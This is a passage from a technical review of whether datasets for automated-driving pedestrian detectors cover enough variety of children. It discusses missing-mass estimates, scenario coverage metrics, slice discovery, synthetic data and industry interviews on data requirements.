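| Age, clothing, visible fraction, light | 130 of 240 | 30 | 3% |
| All six attributes | 300 of 3,600 | 120 | 12% |
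| Each child a separate type | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

In the third row, the dataset fills only 8% of the cells, but those cells would include 88% of the children on the road. The figures differ because the missing mass gives common combinations more weight, while a count of cells does not.

The first row is the most misleading. The one posture that the team has not seen is "in a wheelchair", so the dataset contains no wheelchair users, even though its missing mass of 0.2% looks excellent.

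In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to types with too few examples. They define blind-spot mass as the probability that the next example belongs to a type seen fewer than a chosen number of times. They also define a version that gives more weight to types with worse consequences, which would suit cases such as a child lying in the road.

One dataset contained recordings from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking. Dividing the activities more finely, by sensor angle and movement intensity, raised the number of types from 14 to 44 and then 78, and the blind-spot mass also rose. With an even finer division, about 95% of the mass was in types with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same 95% when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis.

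These figures are less general than they look. Both datasets were small, and the one with 14 activities had 1,533 overlapping five-second windows from two people. The calculation also used the frequencies in the sample, so it left out types that never appeared there. A team could get close to 100% for any dataset by dividing it finely enough.

Counting repeated frames as separate examples makes the estimated missing mass too low. If we classify children by age group, each of our three children is the only example of their group, so the estimate is 3/3, or 100%. If we count the thousand frames instead, no age group appears just once, so the estimate falls to 0%, even though the dataset has no teenagers.

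### What scenario databases can teach

Developers who collect traffic scenarios, such as a car cutting in, must also decide when they have enough. De Gelder and colleagues propose four coverage metrics for this. Tag-based coverage applies their partial-credit formula to every combination of a tag, such as "truck", and a scenario category, such as "cut-in". Time-based coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one category. Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. The fourth metric also measures whether they do so for the whole time they are relevant.

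In the motorway recordings, all 180 combinations of 18 tags and ten categories had at least ten examples, so tag-based coverage with a minimum of ten was 100%. With a minimum of 300, coverage calculated from the published counts is about 94.5%, although 15 combinations fall short and one has only 12 examples. A team should therefore look at the weakest combinations as well as the average.

Tag-based coverage is easy to apply to children, with values such as "night" as tags and postures as categories. Actor-based coverage would become the share of recorded children whom annotators can describe without using "other". If 4% of children are labelled "other", the team should review those children and perhaps add a category. The fourth metric would help when a child is upright at 30 metres but halfway over a fence at 10 metres.

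De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding categories to describe more of the recordings makes it harder to find examples for every category. Adding a category for children on stilts would have the same effect. Also, 300 scenarios are not necessarily 300 independent examples, since all the motorway recordings come from six locations.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask when a team can stop looking for new types of scenario. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like calculating how many packets of football stickers someone must buy to complete an album. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type to the known ones, give it a probability, and simulate how many samples it takes to see every type at least once.

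One example had 45 known types and 50,000 samples. Being 99% sure of finding a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios required 46,561 samples, only slightly more than the 46,000 given by 4.6 / 0.0001, so the paper concluded that the list of types was complete down to that frequency. A type ten times as rare would have required 512,982 samples. Three of the paper's four test distributions, including this one, were invented.

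The criterion assumes that at most one such type is missing. If 100 types were undiscovered, each making up one in 10,000 scenarios, 50,000 samples would have only about a 50% chance of including them all. Hauer and colleagues also warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Similarly, a dataset of 50,000 children recorded only in July could contain no children in snowsuits.

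### Heavy tails

Whether more recording will eventually be enough depends on how many rare types there are. Automated vehicle safety researcher Koopman (2018) compares two cases in the slides for *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every surprise the testing reveals.

In one case, there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The developer sees each type about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the other case, there are 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The developer sees only 1% of them, so after fixing those, the vehicle still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

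A developer could tell these cases apart by estimating the missing mass. Both tests would produce about 1,000 surprises. With 100 types, hardly any would appear just once, so the estimate would be close to 0%. With 100,000 types, about 990 would appear just once, so the estimate would be 99%.

Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and one slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". There is some evidence of heavy tails in how vehicles move. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a power law describes the rare extremes of both human and automated driving. Children's appearance could follow a different pattern.

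In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman describes a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflections of red lights. Each element is ordinary, but the combination may be missing from the training data. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. Koopman argues that there are too many such cases to collect them all, and that the useful question is whether developers can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

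The argument is weaker for appearance than for surprises in general. Koopman's surprises are unsafe by definition, while a detector may well detect a child in a costume it has never seen. A high missing mass for children's appearance is therefore a reason to test the detector on new types, but it doesn't mean the detector will miss them.

### A million pedestrians

Suppose children are 3% of pedestrians, about the share that Li and colleagues found, and one child in 100 belongs to a certain type. Recording 300 children of that type at random takes

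300 / (0.03 × 0.01) = 1,000,000 pedestrians.

This is about 50 times as many people as in CityPersons, which would contain about six children of that type. Because the number of such children in a sample varies by chance, a team would need about 1.1 million pedestrians to be 95% sure of including at least 300 of them. If its cars passed 500 different pedestrians an hour, collecting the data would take 2,200 hours of driving.

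For a type that makes up one child in 1,000, perhaps wheelchair users, the number of pedestrians needed to show that a detector misses at most 1% of the type rises to ten million. By the rule of three, recording 3,000 children is enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one child of that type. That takes about 100,000 pedestrians, a hundredth as many as the detector test.

A team can avoid most of the driving needed to find children who use wheelchairs by inviting them to a test site. The 300 children would still have to differ in the ways that matter, including in the wheelchairs they use. The team would also have to exclude them when estimating the missing mass, because that estimate requires a random sample of the children on the road.

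## Does better coverage lead to fewer missed children?

Searching a million pedestrians for 300 children of one type makes sense only if a detector is more likely to miss children of a type its training data lacks, and if adding examples of that type makes it miss fewer of them. Researchers have tested both conditions, but mostly on cars, household objects or tables of numbers, and seldom on children.

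### Do gaps predict errors?

Cody and Freeman compared the set-difference coverage (the share of one dataset's combinations that another lacks) of the examples a model got right and those it got wrong. They used six tables of data, with 178 to 3,810 rows and four to 13 features. For each table, they made ten random splits, trained three simple classifiers on 80% of the rows, and sorted the other 20% into right and wrong answers. They then compared each group with the training rows, counting combinations of two, three and four features.

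The right and wrong answers had different coverage scores in every case except one, a decision tree on yeast data that was right just 48% of the time. The difference varied a lot between datasets. Metric learning, the step that moves examples of different classes further apart before counting, increased the difference for all three combination sizes in the wine data but reduced it for all three in the rice data.

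Part of the difference may come from how Cody and Freeman counted. They measured the share of the training data's combinations that were missing from each group, because this had tracked errors better in earlier work. But a small group will lack most combinations whichever children it contains. Suppose a training set has all 238 pairs in the six-attribute scheme for children, so it covers every group of children completely. If the detector misses only one child, that child shows 15 pairs, and the group of missed children lacks 94% of the training pairs. Twenty-five well-chosen children whom the detector found could show all 238 pairs and score 0%.

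An accurate classifier makes few errors, so its group of wrong answers is small. Cody and Freeman found that the difference in coverage grew with accuracy, as one would expect if group size explained some of it. Comparing the wrong answers with an equally large random sample of right answers would show whether group size contributes to the difference.

The metric learning also used the correct labels of every row, including the test rows, and a team can't have those labels for children its cars haven't encountered yet. Tables are also very different from road scenes, because each row comes with all its features, whereas a detector has to find the child first and someone has to label the child's posture and clothing.

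The evidence from driving data is mixed. The lidar detector that Jiang and colleagues tested missed rarer objects more often, but the detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* missed straight arms more often than the rarer bent ones. None of these studies tested the question directly for children, which would require counting the training examples in each cell and comparing the counts with the miss rates on separate test images.

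### Starting from the failures

Slice discovery works backwards from the detector's misses. Engineers run the detector on a test set, note whom it missed, and search for groups that have a high miss rate and also share a recognisable property. The shared property is necessary because a list of everyone the detector missed has a miss rate of 100% but doesn't help anyone decide what to record.

If people have attribute labels, a program can rank combinations of attributes by miss rate and size. Without labels, it can group people whose embeddings are close together. Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on their celebrity photographs. The network failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of cases overall. With accurate labels, the six weakest groups all consisted of people in hats.

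Three methods that cluster embeddings also found groups with error rates between 43% and 92%, but these overlapped little with the groups in hats. The worst group from one method, DOMINO, contained 11,726 photographs and 64% of all the failures, so it was too mixed to be much use. Unlike a search through labels, these methods could still find a weakness that nobody had thought to label.

Gannamaneni and colleagues then used automatic tags to search for groups of pedestrians that networks detect poorly. On BDD100K, Faster R-CNN missed an estimated 22% of one group, compared with about 6% of all the pedestrians they included. Age was a significant weakness of another network, tested on railway scenes. But the tag "young" was wrong more often than right in those scenes, so the comparison needs repeating with human labels.

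Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. If a detector misses 10% of all children, it will miss at least three in about 4% of random groups of eight. Among 200 groups of that size, about eight would look that bad by chance. A team should therefore test the detector on new children from a weak group before paying for more training data.

Searching a test set can't reveal a model's weakness on a group that the test set lacks. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, avoid this problem by generating the images. In one experiment, they described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which allowed 18,720 combinations. They chose 1,230 that together covered every combination of values for any three attributes, generated 16 images of each, and looked for descriptions whose images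 classifiers often got wrong.

One such description was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. A classifier called VGG16 labelled 25% of these pictures as snowploughs. A second classifier, ViT-B/16, handled each attribute separately but made the same mistake in 300 of 1,000 pictures that combined them. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and more often in snowy forests, and that the view from behind doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plough. It took at least three attributes to explain most of the variation in this error, so a test set that covered only pairs of attributes could easily have missed it.

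They also found 16 real photographs that matched the description. The classifiers labelled between six and eight of them as snowploughs. One classifier, ConvNeXt-B, made this mistake on six of the photographs but on only 1% of the generated pictures. Sixteen photographs are too few to give a precise error rate, but the generated pictures probably made this classifier look much better than it was.

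Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, did something similar for detectors, using software to recolour a car, turn it and draw a new background. One detector labelled a purple coupé in fog as a suitcase in all 16 pictures. After they turned the car by 10 degrees, the detector recognised it in all 16. A full cell can still contain a failure this narrow, because one value such as "side view" would include both angles.

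In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024), the same researchers placed two cars in each of 1,200 generated scenes. Of the five detectors in their main comparison, YOLOv5x6 had the best average precision on ordinary photographs. But its error score on the generated scenes was 31.5 out of 100, compared with 11.2 for a version of Faster R-CNN. A detector with better average precision can therefore do worse in difficult scenes.

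To check whether such results apply to real images, Boreiko and colleagues compared how errors changed in generated and real images as one car hid more of another. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 means the same order throughout. The check covered only occlusion, and the real images were made by pasting one photographed car over another. All these experiments used cars, which are rigid. A child's body bends in many ways and may be harder for image generators to draw.

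### From 34.0% to 98.5%

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, reports what looks like strong evidence that choosing data by risk finds more failures. Hüger works at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, and its purpose is to choose a small set of frames for close inspection. Each risky slice gets a weight in proportion to

severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability.

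Severity and exposure are the two usual parts of risk. Detectability is how easily the system copes with the condition, and overreliance is the danger that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. A frame's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, plus an optional term for signs of uncertainty.

A language model suggested slices, and Hüger kept six that simple software could tag. Their weights were 0.23 for pedestrians near or behind vehicles, 0.19 for night, 0.15 for small or distant pedestrians, 0.11 for glare, 0.08 for crowds and 0.05 for blur. The experiment used 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset and a small detector, YOLOv8n. Hüger selected 200 frames at random, 200 by a simple rule and the 200 with the highest risk scores, then counted the frames where the detector missed someone in a risky condition.

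| Selection | Frames with a relevant miss | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple rule | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Highest risk | 98.5% | 87.3% |

Most of the increase follows from the definition of a relevant miss. A frame counts only if it belongs to at least one risk slice, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belong to none. Even if the detector had missed someone in all 366 remaining frames, random selection would have scored only 36.6% on average. It scored 34.0%, so nearly every frame that could count did. The risk-based selection took all 200 of its frames from the risk slices, so all of them could count.

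The detector was also so weak that almost any frame with several people would contain a miss. If a detector misses each pedestrian independently with 90% probability, a frame with two pedestrians has a 99% chance of at least one miss. The selected frames with small pedestrians had about 13 annotated people each. Testing whether the slices pick out harder pedestrians would require a better detector and a comparison of miss rates inside and outside the slices.

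In this experiment, the share of pedestrians missed was lower in the high-risk frames. Hüger attributes this to the selected set having more frames in which the detector found at least one person. The software used the detector's own output to tag small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector missed a child standing alone on an otherwise ordinary street, the frame would get none of these tags, so its risk score would be zero. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's weaknesses.

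The risk-based selection also did badly on rare conditions. Only three of the 1,000 frames had glare. The simple rule selected all three, but the risk-based selection took none, because small pedestrians had a higher weight and appeared in plenty of frames. The experiment had no slice for children, but such a slice could be left out in the same way unless it had a high weight or reserved places. Hüger suggests combining risk scores with quotas for each slice, and stating which slices have too little evidence. Both suggestions are sensible however one interprets the 98.5% figure.

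### Four ways to fill a gap

A team that wants more images of crouching children can record more traffic, stage scenes, build them in a simulator or produce them with a generative model. Real recordings have the right appearance and sensor noise, but the team has to wait for such children to appear. Adding images of wheelchair users more than halved the miss rate in the study by Barzamini and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the new bounding boxes.

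Researchers who stage a scene can choose the posture, distance and light, and record it with the car's own sensors. Dangerous scenes, such as a child lying in front of a moving car, need a dummy, as in official tests. Staged datasets can easily lack variety, so a detector trained on the Montréal images from Liu and colleagues might partly learn to recognise the three wheelchairs or the car park in them.

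Simulators can show a child in danger without putting anyone at risk. *Diffusion Dataset Generation* (2023) gives children playing in the street as an example of what real data often lacks. It also describes earlier work in which Huang and Ramanan rendered pedestrians in unusual situations with a game engine and used a neural network to select the most realistic images. *MOTSynth* (2021), which presents a large dataset of computer-generated pedestrians, found that the pedestrians' diversity mattered far more than the amount of data. Rendering many images of the same few children would therefore probably help little.

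Generative models can add new objects to real street scenes, but the results need checking. *VERIA* (2026) generates rare objects for camera and lidar together, and discards those with the wrong content or an implausible shape. For lidar alone, *RareBoost3D* (Lin, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) provides synthetic scans with many more objects from rare classes. It also trains the network to represent real and synthetic objects of the same class similarly, and reports better results on real scans.

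### Does filling the gap help?

Adding synthetic examples of a rare object can sometimes greatly improve detection of it. In *M4World* (2026), a detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1.0% of trucks carrying trees. After the researchers added 500 synthetic clips, it found 69.7%, and its score on ordinary data barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%. The researchers had first adapted their generator using a few clips of these trucks, so a team would need at least a few real examples to copy this method.

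Gains are typically smaller. *SynthDrive* (2025) added 20% synthetic data to nuScenes, which improved average precision by 2.1% overall and by 4.0% for motorcycles. *Gen-n-Val* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) added generated objects to a dataset of everyday things. The score for rare categories rose by 5.1 points with 60,306 extra objects and by 7.6 points with 727,393, about twelve times as many.

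Synthetic data can also make a model worse at recognizing rare classes. *TMI* (2026) compares ways of generating images only for rare classes of everyday objects. One method, DiverGen, lowered the average precision for those classes from 41.4 to 34.5, which the paper attributes to less realistic images. Editing real images instead improved the score.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) treats a whole region as the coverage gap and measures how well synthetic images of that region can replace real recordings. The figures are average precision for two detectors.

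| Training images | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the target region | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Real, from elsewhere | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Synthetic only | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real from elsewhere, plus synthetic | 51.0 | 55.8 |

DETR3D did better when trained on synthetic images of the target region than on real images from another region, while PETR did slightly worse. Combining the two sets worked best for both detectors, slightly better even than real images from the target region. Some of that gain may come from quantity, because the combined set has more images than either of its parts. The results cover all objects in a region, so a rare child would hardly affect them.

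The experiment closest to the question about children used surveillance images. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* generated images of people under 16 with a text-to-image model, then trained a network to recognise attributes of people in cropped images. The table gives the F1 score for "under 16", which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. A dose of 100% means one generated image for each real image of someone under 16.

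| Dose | RAPv1 | RAPv2 | RAPzs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 70.1 | 59.0 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 71.6 | 44.7 |
| 100% | 76.8 | 71.8 | 48.0 |
| 200% | 77.1 | 72.1 | 56.1 |
| 300% | 78.1 | 72.8 | 58.7 |
| 400% | 78.7 | 72.3 | 52.9 |
| 500% | 76.2 | 72.1 | 56.4 |

Adding generated images of children helped a little on RAPv1 and RAPv2, but every amount tested lowered the score on RAPzs. RAPzs is the most relevant to driving because nobody in its test images appears in its training images, just as most people a car encounters don't appear in its training data. The RAPzs scores vary so much that they may depend on only a few children, so it isn't certain that the generated images did harm, but there is no sign that they helped there.

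The average over all attributes would have hidden this. When the researchers added generated images for baldness, short skirts and under-16s together, the average F1 score on RAPzs rose only from 78.2 to 78.6. Adding images sometimes even hurt the attribute they showed, as generated images of short skirts lowered the score for short skirts at every amount tested on all three datasets.

This experiment tested whether a network could recognise a child after another program had found and cropped the person. A detector has to find the child in a whole street scene, and generated children could be more or less useful for that than for recognising children in cropped images.

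### Why a synthetic child may not fill the cell

Computer-generated images differ from photographs in ways that people may not notice. Photographs contain camera noise, blur and daylight reflected off the road onto a child's clothes, while a rendered child may have smoother skin, sharper edges and a shadow that doesn't quite match the street. Researchers call this the domain gap. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites several studies in which models trained only on synthetic data did far worse on real images. Its method inserts virtual pedestrians into real street scenes and uses a network to match the lighting.

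Suppose every crouching child in the training data is synthetic and every upright child is real. The detector could learn that an unnaturally sharp outline near the ground means a child. It would then detect new synthetic crouching children easily but be no better at detecting a real child crouching behind a bin. A coverage table would still show the cell for crouching children as full.

Making synthetic images look worse can reduce the difference, but only up to a point. The researchers who generated the under-16s also blurred their images and added noise to imitate a security camera. They tested three strengths on the attribute "bald". The F1 score on RAPzs rose from 37.5 to 40.0 with a medium amount of noise but fell to 23.5 with the largest amount.

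A synthetic child may not have the attributes its cell requires. In a test by Metzen and colleagues, about 89% of the generated cars appeared to match the requested colour, type and background in an automatic check. At that rate, about 33 of 300 "crouching children at night" would belong in another cell. The other 267 might all have similar faces and clothes, because generators tend to produce what is common in their training data. Metzen and colleagues warn that if a generator can't produce images of a marginalised group, their method can't find a classifier's weakness on that group.

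*Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026) describes WheelPose, which generates images of wheelchair users to train software that locates body joints. The paper credits WheelPose with handling joints hidden by the wheelchair, but notes that such rendered images often differ so much from photographs that models trained on them may do poorly in the real world.

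Differences between synthetic and real images matter more in a test set than in a training set. If synthetic training images are poor, a test on real children will reveal it. If the test images are synthetic, the detector may miss children because they look artificial, or find them because they stand out from the background, so the team can't tell what the miss rate would be for real children. The team can partly check this by generating images of children for cells that also have plenty of real ones and comparing the miss rates. If the rates agree for upright children at several distances and light levels, the synthetic results for crouching children are more credible.

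Moustafa and colleagues propose a loop that uses synthetic images for both testing and training. Engineers generate test images from the requirements, find the conditions where the detector performs badly, generate training images for those conditions, retrain the detector and repeat. The team would keep the number of tests manageable by covering combinations of a few attributes, and use larger combinations only where safety requires it. The approach is reasonable, but the paper reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that the loop reduces misses. The team still plans to study how differences in appearance affect the results.

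The loop could also appear to work when it doesn't, because the same pipeline generates both the training and test images. A detector could score better each round just by learning what the generated children look like. Testing each retrained detector on images of real children from outside the loop would guard against this.

### When does a gap matter?

A detector's overall risk is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the traffic times the detector's risk on that group. Moustafa and colleagues write this out and conclude that even small errors on rare groups can significantly raise the total. But the formula multiplies a rare group's errors by its small share, so small errors on a rare group add very little unless their consequences are unusually severe. With made-up figures for 100,000 children, the calculation looks like this:

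| Group | Share of children | Miss rate | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In costume (rare but easy) | 0.1% | 5% | 5 |
| Partly hidden (common but hard) | 20% | 40% | 8,000 |
| Lying in the road (rare and hard) | 0.1% | 90% | 90 |

A coverage measure would count children in costumes as a gap in most datasets. But if a detector already finds 95% of these children because it recognises their legs and the way they walk, adding hundreds more training images of them would barely reduce the number it misses.

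Partly hidden children account for nearly all the misses, but a coverage score wouldn't show a gap, because a large dataset contains plenty of them. Jiang and colleagues argue that hard examples can contain too little information, so adding more of the same images may not help. A sharper camera, a second sensor in another position or a lower speed near parked cars might help more.

Only a small share of the misses, 90, are of children lying in the road. But if each were 100 times as likely to be fatal as any other miss, together they would count as much as 9,000 other misses, more than all the misses of partly hidden children. Gaps like this are the most worth filling, with real or staged images where possible and synthetic ones to add variety in training.

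The coverage count is the same for children in costume and children lying in the road, so a team has to test the detector on both to learn whether it misses one group more often. The team could start by filming ten different children from a parked car as they lie on a closed road. A detector that misses half of all children lying in the road would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of finding all ten, so this test would be enough to reveal a weakness that large.

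## How do engineering teams decide that they have enough variety?

Engineers have to decide when to stop collecting data even if they can't measure its variety. Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022, asking 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company how they specify and collect data. The interviewees thought variety was important but had no agreed way to measure it.

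At a workshop afterwards, 25 people from the industry, including five of the interviewees, voted on which data problems mattered most. Variation ranked first among the data quality topics, with five of the 46 votes on data (11%), while correctness got two (4%). With so few votes, a different group could easily have ranked them the other way round.

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) draws on the same interviews and quotes the question about children more fully. The interviewee wondered whether to divide the space by what is inside the bounding box, by the size of the box, or by the conditions around it. These options roughly match attributes of the person, the view and the scene, so the interviewee already had sensible ideas for attributes but found it hard to know when the children in the data varied enough.

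### Written targets

One interviewee's team writes Word documents that describe the distribution and quantity of the data to collect. Recording can stop when the data matches the document. Anyone can check such a target, and a carmaker can put it in a contract, but it covers only what the team thought to list. A thousand frames of the same three children could satisfy a document that asks for 1,000 annotated children, 10% of them at night and 30% partly hidden.

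A minimum number of annotated images is even easier to meet without adding variety, because a team could film the same three children for longer. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example of how to test such a requirement. Datasets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 images pass, and those with 9,000 or fewer fail. Another dataset of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 are annotated.

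Habibullah and colleagues describe a more informative approach, in which engineers sort camera images by the conditions listed in the ODD. If the ODD includes snow and the dataset has no images of snow, the team knows what to film next. But if the ODD lists road users only as "pedestrians", the comparison can't show that the dataset has no crouching children. They also note that teams can't collect data in every possible context and need to sample the most common conditions efficiently, which could leave rare road users such as children until last.

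The ODD may change during the project. According to Heyn and colleagues, carmakers and suppliers often don't fully know it at the start and discover it together as they develop the system. Heyn and colleagues therefore advise companies to accept that they will have to write a data specification in several rounds. Kroth and colleagues propose a recording process that also has several rounds and ends when the team has "adequate coverage" of the target ODD, but they give no number for "adequate".

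### Accuracy and uncertainty

Another interviewee described a loop in which the team records data, annotates it, trains a model, and checks the accuracy for each class. If accuracy is low for a class, the team looks for more examples of it. This only helps with children if they are labeled as their own class, and even then the average can hide low accuracy on children in rare postures.

The team also has to decide what accuracy is good enough. Interviewees told Habibullah and colleagues that their targets were confidential, but one wondered whether recognising 99% would be enough.

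A new version of a detector may improve on some groups and get worse on others. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers. One machine-learning engineer said a decline is acceptable if it comes with a more important improvement elsewhere. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide which improvements are more important. A team that looked only at the overall miss rate might accept a much worse result for children in return for a slightly better one for adults.

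Another interviewee in the same study calculates accuracy for each scenario and judges by the lowest result. This protects children much better, provided the scenarios include them.

Some teams choose new data by looking for images where the model is uncertain, and could stop when few such images remain. This works well for finding children whom the detector partly recognises. But a detector that mistakes a crouching child in a grey coat for part of a wall may be certain that nobody is there, so the team would never select the image.

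Models can also help check annotations. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners between April and June 2026, nine of them in automotive and other safety-critical AI. One engineer's team trains a model on its annotations, runs the model on all the data, and re-examines the recordings where the model and the annotations disagree most. The team can find mistakes this way on a much larger scale than by manual checking.

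The paper points out that the method is circular, because the model learned from the same kind of annotations it is now checking. If annotators often overlook children behind parked cars, the model may learn to overlook them too. Its output then matches the annotations, so nobody looks at the recording again.

### Searching fleet recordings

A company's recordings may already contain rare cases. An interviewee in the study by Habibullah and colleagues gave the example of animals, which are hard to record on purpose, so engineers have to search for the frames that contain them. A team could stop when its searches no longer find anything new.

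*Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes how the dashcam company Nexar searched for more training clips for its model, which predicts collisions from video. Nexar trained the first version on about 40,000 clips, which included too few animal crossings, night-time junctions and scenes in bad weather. The company then ran this model on millions of unlabelled drives, and people reviewed every clip that it rated above a certain level of risk. This review and a separate search for rare events increased the dataset to 178,500 labelled videos.

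A search by collision risk will probably miss children standing quietly on the kerb, although a detector needs examples of them too. It may also miss children the model doesn't detect. Nexar's test set has 888 clips in ten rare groups, an average of about 89 per group. By the rule of three, a model that made no errors on 89 independent clips could still have an error rate as high as about 3%.

If a search for crouching children finds none, the recordings may contain none, or the search may have missed them. To find out which, a team could add 20 clips of crouching children to the recordings and count how many the search returns.

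Companies have published more about their search methods than about the variety of people in their data. Waymo's researchers reported detection scores for their rarest pedestrians but not how many of those pedestrians were children. In 2025 Nvidia released about 1,700 hours of driving data from Europe and North America, but a 2026 paper by Kroth and colleagues lists it with zero object classes because none were available at the time of writing. Without class labels, outsiders have to find and label the children in the recordings before they can count them.

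### When progress slows or the money runs out

An interviewee from the annotation company told Heyn and colleagues that annotating more frames helps a lot when a team has few, but helps less after some point. A team that stops there may be stopping too early for children, who are such a small share of most test sets that the overall miss rate can level off while the detector is still getting much better at finding them.

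Performance can also level off because the new data resembles the old. A team that keeps recording outside the same school might see no further improvement and wrongly conclude that data on more children wouldn't help.

Engineering teams often decide how much variety is enough based on their budget. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. Some teams had enough annotators for only 20% of the data they had collected. Annotators sometimes skipped rare or ambiguous cases to meet their quotas, and one company reduced its manual checks from 10% of the annotations to 5%. Gaps in the coverage of rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews.

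Children that the car filmed can still be missing from the labelled dataset. If the recordings contain ten children in wheelchairs and the team labels a random 20% of the recordings, it will label two of them on average, and has an 11% chance of labelling none. The chance is higher if annotators skip the cases that take longest to label.

Leaving a child unlabeled in an annotated image can be worse than leaving out the whole image. Unless the annotator marks the area to be ignored, the training algorithm treats the child as background, and the detector learns not to report children who look similar.

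Spending less on annotation may not save money overall. One expert estimated that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling the data properly at the start. Running out of money also doesn't show that a dataset has enough variety, so a team that stops for this reason should at least record the gaps it knows about.

### Who is responsible for the missing children?

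Several companies usually share the work. The carmaker decides what the car should do, a supplier develops the perception system, and another company may annotate the images. A supplier told Heyn and colleagues that customers often give abstract requirements, such as never missing a single pedestrian. Carmakers also press suppliers for better-defined quality measures, which the suppliers find hard to provide. One interviewee said a carmaker can't simply trust a supplier's assurance that the system will work, and has to find out what data the supplier used.

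Instructions can also change on the way to the annotators. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 recurring types of error, including missing attributes, omitted rare cases and poor hand-offs between teams. According to one expert, carmakers may not share their requirements directly with suppliers, and the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. For example, a carmaker might ask for varied pedestrians of all ages, but its supplier might order only 100,000 boxes around pedestrians. Even if the annotation company draws every box accurately, nobody can count the children because the labels don't include age.

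Gopinath and colleagues found that teams are responsible for individual data sources, models or checks, but that nobody is responsible for the whole chain. A defect can therefore pass through several stages that each look correct. As one remedy, Heyn and colleagues recommend that teams record why they selected each set of data, so that they can trace a failure back to that decision.

Even a well-written requirement can go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham use "requirements debt" to mean the problems that incomplete, ambiguous or outdated requirements cause later. They found that companies often change sensors and models faster than they update the requirements. For example, a team might require 300 children between 50 and 89 pixels tall. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a child 1.0 m tall is in this range at distances of about 22 to 40 metres. If the team switches to a camera with a focal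 length of 3,000 pixels, the range becomes about 34 to 60 metres, and the requirement no longer covers such children at 22 to 34 metres.

There is little sign that measures of variety have improved since 2022. An expert interviewed for the study of annotation errors said there is still no universal benchmark for comparing annotation providers. Gopinath and colleagues report that practitioners judge whether data is representative by how well it covers the situations in which the system must behave safely. This is a better aim than collecting many images, but teams still need a list of those situations. All six of these interview papers have authors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and two pairs seem to draw on the same interviewees. None repeats an earlier survey, so they can't establish a trend.

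### SMIRK's eight pedestrians

Companies rarely show outsiders how they decide how much variety is enough, but SMIRK's developers published every step for their simulated emergency braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The simulated car drives on rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The developers required the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. To be relevant, every image has to show a road in the ODD from the car's point of view. To be complete, the data has to include all types of pedestrians in the ODD, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, and from every angle at which the camera can see an upright person.

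The developers adapted an earlier set of requirements that used the word "sufficient". They replaced it with more specific wording, such as "complete range" and "all types". They could be this specific because the simulator's catalogue has only eight human figures, seven adults and a boy. Each figure goes through the same 616 scenarios, which differ in the figure's speed, direction and position.

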